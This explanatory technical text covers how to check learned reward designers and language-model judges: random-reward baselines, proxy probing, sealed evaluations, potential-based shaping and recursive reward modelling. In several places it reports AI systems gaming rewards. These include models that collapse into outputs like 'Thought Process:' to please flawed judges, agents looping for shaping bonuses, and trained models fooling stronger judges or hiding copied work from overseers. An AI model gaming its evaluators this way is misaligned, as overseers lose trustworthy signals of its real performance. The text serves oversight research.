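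To test whether a judge passes on a suspected trait, one can train two identical copies of a student under judges that differ only in that trait. Comparing a single student before and after training can mislead, as it did with the sloth judge. Training two copies doubles the compute, so this test makes most sense for short runs.

It is unclear how much of this matters for large systems. Kim and Choi's student models had fewer than two billion parameters, trained for 80 steps and produced nonsense text. Longer training could let the effect build up, or changes in the student's policy could cancel it. Ordinary answers give a judge's preferences more ways to affect its scores, but they also give the judge more legitimate reasons to prefer one answer to another.

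The form of the score may matter just as much. Kim and Choi used exact log-probabilities, but many judges output only a grade or a verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion. Such coarse verdicts may lose a faint signal, as the weak results with Magistrali and colleagues' written verdicts suggest. The most useful next experiment would be to train larger twins on ordinary questions, using judges that write grades, and check whether users notice any difference in the replies.

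## Checking the designer itself

A designer's high outer score may come from the subordinate, from luck, from a flaw in the score, or from the designer having seen the test. The five checks below help distinguish these explanations. They assume a finished designer, so the unit tests for hidden incentives should be run first. The sealed evaluation comes last because it can be used only once.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
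|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the designer with no designer, a fixed objective and a random designer | Gains that the designer did not cause | A designer that raises the score in a way nobody wanted |
| 2. Train fresh subordinates on the final objective | Overfitting to the subordinate | Faults that affect every learner tried |
| 3. Probe cases where the outer score and a likely proxy diverge | A designer that has learned the proxy | Proxies that nobody thought of |
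| 4. Track the designed reward against a grounded measure | Exploits and collusion that develop during training | Errors in the grounded measure |
| 5. Score the chosen designer once on a sealed evaluation | Lucky selection and tuning to the tests | Anything the evaluation does not measure |

### What a random designer can achieve

The case for using random rewards as a baseline comes from language models trained on automatically marked answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such marking. In one study, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the baseline, someone who saw a 21-point gain from a learned designer would probably have called the designer a success.

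The gains were small or negative for models from two other families, and they largely vanished on a newer mathematics contest. The cause is disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) cites the view that training mostly brings out answers the model had already memorized. The supporting evidence is that the Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with under 4% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

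A baseline is useful even while the explanation is unsettled, but it has to use the same learner. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers and random rewards, and the results differed. Builders who use a fresh subordinate for the second check therefore need to repeat the baselines with it.

Every baseline should get the same total computing budget as the designer. The fixed objective should also go through the same selection, which was the control missing from the GERS study. If the outer loop keeps the best of 60 copies, the fixed-objective baseline should too. An easy way to make a random designer is to take an existing outer loop and shuffle the outer scores among the candidates before selection. The objectives then change as often as before, but selection no longer depends on the results.

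### Choosing which proxies to probe

For the third check, builders list proxies, features that usually accompany a high outer score, such as long answers or movement to the right. They then construct cases where a proxy and a high score don't occur together. A frozen designer can write objectives for these cases, and a judge can score answers that have only the proxy. Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model judges approved an answer consisting of a single colon. When a model trained with a judge that had this kind of weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

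There are usually more candidate proxies than there is time to test. Egashira and others ran an experiment, which Gupta and Joshi describe, that suggests how to rank them. They planted faults in the grading of arithmetic answers. The damage roughly followed the product of how much extra reward a trigger earned and how often the untrained model already produced it. A fault that rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A fault that gave its reward only half of the time did no such damage, because the trigger earned too little extra reward.

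Suppose answers with a bulleted list earn 0.2 more reward than equally good answers without one, and 30% of the subordinate's answers contain a list. Multiplying the extra reward by the frequency gives 0.06. A strange symbol that earns an extra 1.0 but appears in one answer in a thousand gives 0.001. The list is more urgent, although the error in the symbol's reward is larger. The extra reward and the frequency both change during training, so the ranking needs updating.

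### A second curve on the training plot

The fourth check needs a measure that the subordinate does not train on, computed on a sample of its current work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The model's reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. A plot of the designed reward alone would have looked like steady progress.

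The sample has to come from the current subordinate. In one study in the survey, a model that marked answers without a reference caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. That study did not involve training, but a subordinate that improves during training could plausibly cause the same decline.

Averages can also hide losses. In another study, models trained without outside answers maintained or improved their first-attempt accuracy, yet they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and became able to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before. Tracking a few hundred individual problems as well as the mean is therefore worthwhile.

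If a grounded measure takes little enough compute to run at every step, it should be part of the training reward, and a different measure should be used for tracking. Occasional use may not be enough. In the experiment with planted faults, using the true reward at every tenth step turned some permanent plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

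### Why the final evaluation has to be sealed

Suppose an outer loop produces 100 designers that are equally good, so that subordinates trained by any of them succeed 80% of the time. The builders test each one on 400 episodes. The standard error of each measured success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02.$$

By luck alone, some of the designers will score above 0.80, and the outer loop keeps the one with the highest score. For 100 independent draws from a bell curve, the largest lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

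$$0.80 + 2.51 \times 0.02 \approx 0.85.$$

The winner looks 0.05 better than it is, even though every individual test was fair. With 10 designers the bias would be about 0.03, and with 1,000 about 0.065.

Testing the winner again on 400 new episodes removes this bias, because luck in the old episodes doesn't affect the new ones. Reducing the bias by testing every designer more thoroughly takes far more episodes, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number. Cutting the bias from 0.05 to 0.01 this way would take 25 times as many episodes, a million instead of 40,000.

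Real designers differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner scores about 0.07 above the average designer, and half of that lead is luck. The outer loop's choice is still reasonable, but the winner's score is too high.

An evaluation is no longer sealed once the builders have used its result to adjust the designer. Suppose they make adjustments, test the designer on the same kind of evaluation again and report the best of ten attempts. If the adjustments made no real difference, the reported score is again about 0.03 too high. The builders should therefore set the pass mark in advance and report the first sealed score, whatever it is. If they then change the designer, they need a new evaluation.

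This calculation ignores random variation in the subordinate's training, so a proper standard error should be computed from several freshly trained subordinates and will often be larger. The calculation also assumes that no designer can see the test. A designer that can read the questions may gain far more than 0.05, which is why RSI Arena and Athanor kept their test questions out of the agents' reach.

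### Limits on what a designer may write

The five checks find faults after a designer has made them, but restricting what the designer may write can prevent some of them. In DoorKey, for example, a program could reject any reward function whose bonuses can add up to more than 0.5 per episode. If the function contains no penalties and rewards are not discounted, an agent that never finished could then earn at most 0.5, while one that finished would earn at least 1.

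Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a restriction that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses only a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. The subordinate keeps the task's own reward and receives an additional reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

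Adding up the discounted extra rewards over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount both times, so the two terms cancel. If the task goes on indefinitely and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

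Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the effect with a bicycle that has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. The direct route from the first place gives a total reward of 100 − 3 = 97.

Suppose a designer tries to speed up learning by adding 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can keep earning reward this way forever and never needs to reach the goal. Klassen quotes a case from 1998 in which an agent with this kind of reward rode in circles around its starting point.

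Now let the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 3 on top of the usual 1, so it earns −4. The loop earns 2 − 4 = −2, as in the original task. The direct route earns 106, which is the original 97 plus the difference of 9 in potential between the start and the goal.

The factor $\gamma$ matters when later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from a place with potential 0 to one with potential 3 adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Moving back adds −3 one step later, which is worth −2.7 at the start, so the loop adds nothing. If the designer rewarded the plain difference in potential, without $\gamma$, the loop would add 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. That is less than the penalty for the two moves, 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but riding back and forth would again give a net gain if the two potentials differed by more than 19.

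### Conditions for the guarantee

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out several conditions that are easy to break in practice. One is that when an episode ends, the potential must have a value that the agent cannot influence, normally zero. Otherwise an agent in DoorKey could stay in a high-potential state until time runs out and keep the gain. A network's learned potential will not be zero at the end of an episode unless the builders force it to be.

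A designer may also revise the potential while the subordinate learns. The guarantee still holds if, for each move, the subordinate receives $\gamma$ times the new state's potential at the time of arrival, minus the old state's potential at the time of departure. But many algorithms reuse stored experience, and this can mix potentials from before and after a revision. Suppose the potential of a place rises from 3 to 5, and a program updates the stored reward for arriving there but not the one for leaving. Without discounting, the subordinate then gains 2 in extra reward from every recorded visit.

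Most designers in the literature work without this restriction. Bahrpeyma notes that searching for rewards that raise an outer score does not by itself preserve the best policy. Wang and colleagues say the same about the functions their language model wrote for DoorKey. A fairly simple remedy is to have the model write only $\Phi$ and a fixed program compute $F$. Bahrpeyma cites a recent preprint that derives a potential from the preferences of a model that can interpret images.

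Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment without further assumptions. Later work has found other forms that are safe under such assumptions, but the proofs need careful checking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how one method for converting arbitrary advice into a potential turned out to change the best policy.

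Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the task's own reward, even if that reward is wrong. If DoorKey counted bumping into the door as finishing, bumping into the door would still be the best policy under any potential. The theorem also does not help where a judge supplies the entire reward, because there is no separate task reward to preserve.

### When a safe reward teaches badly

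Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping can impair learning. They prove that it doesn't change the average policy-gradient update and can make individual updates noisier. The average stays the same because it depends only on differences between actions, and the extra rewards from any state onwards add up to the same amount whichever action the agent takes.

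Shaping can change how noisy a subordinate's updates are without changing their average. Suppose the subordinate picks action A or action B with equal probability, earns 1 for A or 0 for B, and the episode then ends. With the sigmoid policy used earlier for the two-action example, the update is 0.5 times the reward after A and −0.5 times the reward after B. The two possible updates are therefore 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the starting state has a potential of 3, shaping subtracts 3 from both rewards. The updates become −1 and 1.5, which still average 0.25 but have a standard deviation of 1.25. A potential of 0.5 would make both updates 0.25 and remove the noise.

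Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of its actions' values. The potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding a constant to all potentials can speed up learning, although it doesn't change the best policy.

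The 2023 paper also compared ways of using a helper reward on two classic control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. In MountainCar, it tries to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and a score near 1 is good.

| | CartPole, helpful reward | CartPole, misleading reward | MountainCar, helpful reward | MountainCar, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper reward simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
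| Helper reward used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The theorem doesn't cover the failure with the helpful CartPole reward, because that reward depended on the agent's action, while a potential may depend only on the state. Suppose the reward is 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that acts well twice in a row gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for its first action. If it acts badly and then well, it gets 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 for the first. The formula has turned a reward for good actions into a penalty, which also explains why it did so well with the misleading reward. The theorem may well apply to the result for speed in MountainCar, because speed is part of the car's state. If it does, the formula left the best policy unchanged, but the agent never learned it.

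BARFI, the alternative in that paper, is itself a two-level system. Its outer loop learns weights for the task's reward and the helper reward, plus a correction term, and adjusts all of them to raise the score on the task's reward alone. If the helper reward misleads the agent, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero or below. In a grid world with a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, BARFI learned to penalize the agent for going there. It also favours rewards that work for a short-sighted learner, because the agent can then learn sooner whether an action was good.

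Like the method of Kusaka and colleagues, BARFI differentiates the subordinate's final policy, so it does not need to store the whole training run. But because it uses warm starts, a good score may reflect earlier rewards as well as the final one. BARFI protects against a bad helper reward by adding another learned designer, which itself needs all five checks. Potential-based shaping needs fewer, since a program can verify the form of the reward. When state-based advice is available, it makes sense to try shaping before a learned mixture.

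### Checking the checker

If the reward comes from a judge, no formula can verify that it is correct. The usual remedy is to check the judge with a second model, which may also be wrong.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the underlying difficulty the reward-engineering problem. An overseer has to turn a record of an agent's behaviour into a reward, calculated so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions. The overseer is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions itself and may take as long as it likes.

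An overseer that is smarter than the agent can still fail to catch cheating, because the agent may know something the overseer doesn't. Suppose the agent has to paint an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed to see only that one picture, but the overseer might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to detect the copying. Showing the overseer which pictures the agent looked at would help, unless the agent had memorized the original in its weights.

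Replacing evaluation with imitation causes other problems. An expert may stack blocks quickly and almost never knock them over, so its demonstrations don't show that a clumsier agent should work slowly. Inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour doesn't solve this, because perfect towers don't show whether a short tower is better than an unstable one.

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot evaluate alone. People train an initial agent, $A_1$, with a reward model fitted to their own feedback. $A_1$ then helps them evaluate the work of $A_2$, which later helps them evaluate $A_3$, and so on. If $A_2$ writes a novel, for instance, the agents helping to evaluate it might summarize the plot and check whether the characters develop consistently, which are both easier than writing the novel.

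The proposal depends on work usually being easier to evaluate than to produce. This is true of some problems. For example, checking that a route visits every town exactly once is quick, but finding such a route can take exponentially long with known methods. The painting shows that this can fail even for tasks that sound simple.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. As a rough model, let $e_k$ be the error rate in percentage points at level $k$. Each level adds one point of its own and passes on a multiple $a$ of the previous level's errors:

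$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + 1, \qquad e_1 = 1.$$

If the people and their helpers catch half of the inherited errors, $a$ is 0.5 and the error rate never exceeds 2%. If each inherited error leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, $a$ is 1.5 and the rate reaches 13% by level 5. The scheme therefore depends on whether $a$ is below 1, and nobody has measured $a$ for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

### Does this only move the question?

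A natural objection is that neither approach solves the original problem. Builders who did not know how to give a system the right goal have split it into an agent and an evaluator, and must now give the evaluator the right goal. If they fail, the agent will learn the evaluator's mistakes.

Moving the question is still worthwhile if doing so makes it easier to answer. The evaluator's task may be smaller, people may be able to inspect its verdicts one at a time, and builders can correct it before the agent does any harm. How much this helps depends on the same assumption that evaluation is easier. For tasks where evaluation isn't easier, the objection seems right to me to the extent that a second learned model adds work without adding knowledge.

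Detecting agents that intend to deceive an evaluator is also not enough, since an agent can learn to exploit a flaw without planning to. Stronger evaluators can be exploited too. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the better judge meant to measure real quality.

### Three checks with one blind spot

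Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of bad objectives. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If they all fail on the same cases, the three together still miss 20%, and the second and third add nothing.

Most real combinations fall in between. Suppose 5% of bad objectives fool every check, and the mistakes on the rest are independent. Each check then misses 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%, of the rest. Together they miss

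$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158^3 \approx 0.054.$$

Nearly all of that 5.4% comes from the shared blind spot. Three more checks of the same kind would lower it only to 5.0%.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Using judges from different model families should reduce this overlap, but it is better to measure it by planting 100 known faults and counting how many get past all three checks. If the checks make independent mistakes and each misses 20% of faults, about one should get through. If ten get through, the checks are missing the same kinds of faults, and builders can examine those ten to find out which kinds.

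Training on several rewards at once has a similar limit. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to do well on a set of rewards that fit an expert's demonstrations, because any one of them may be wrong. Their guarantees require the set to include a reward that matches the task.

Even independent checks can let a bad objective through if an outer loop keeps searching. If the checks together miss 0.8% of bad objectives, the chance that at least one of 100 different bad objectives passes is $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or about 55%. An outer loop that prefers objectives that pass the checks and score highly may well select that one. Some checks should therefore stay outside the loop, so that their results do not influence the search.

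### Where the regress can end

The chain of checkers can stop at something that nobody trained, such as running a program to see its output, applying the rules of a game to determine who won, or using a proof checker to confirm each step of a proof. Someone still has to make sure that the check matches the intended goal. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

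A modest amount of outside checking can help a lot. In one study in the survey, models that trained on their own majority answers stopped collapsing when researchers supplied correct answers for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems. Supplying the same number of answers for randomly chosen problems did not prevent the collapse.

People can also end the chain by examining a random sample thoroughly. If 1% of cases were faulty, the chance of finding no fault among 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. This applies only to faults the examiners would recognize and to cases like the ones they sampled. A rare fault with severe consequences could easily be missing from the sample.

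For some tasks, nothing yet ends the regress. No program can test whether a research plan will prove fruitful in ten years, and people may be unable to judge long technical work beyond their expertise. Recursive reward modelling is meant for these tasks, but it works only if the error rate stays under control from one level to the next. There is also little evidence about agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks used for such agents, but no studies of what happens when agents train against those checks.
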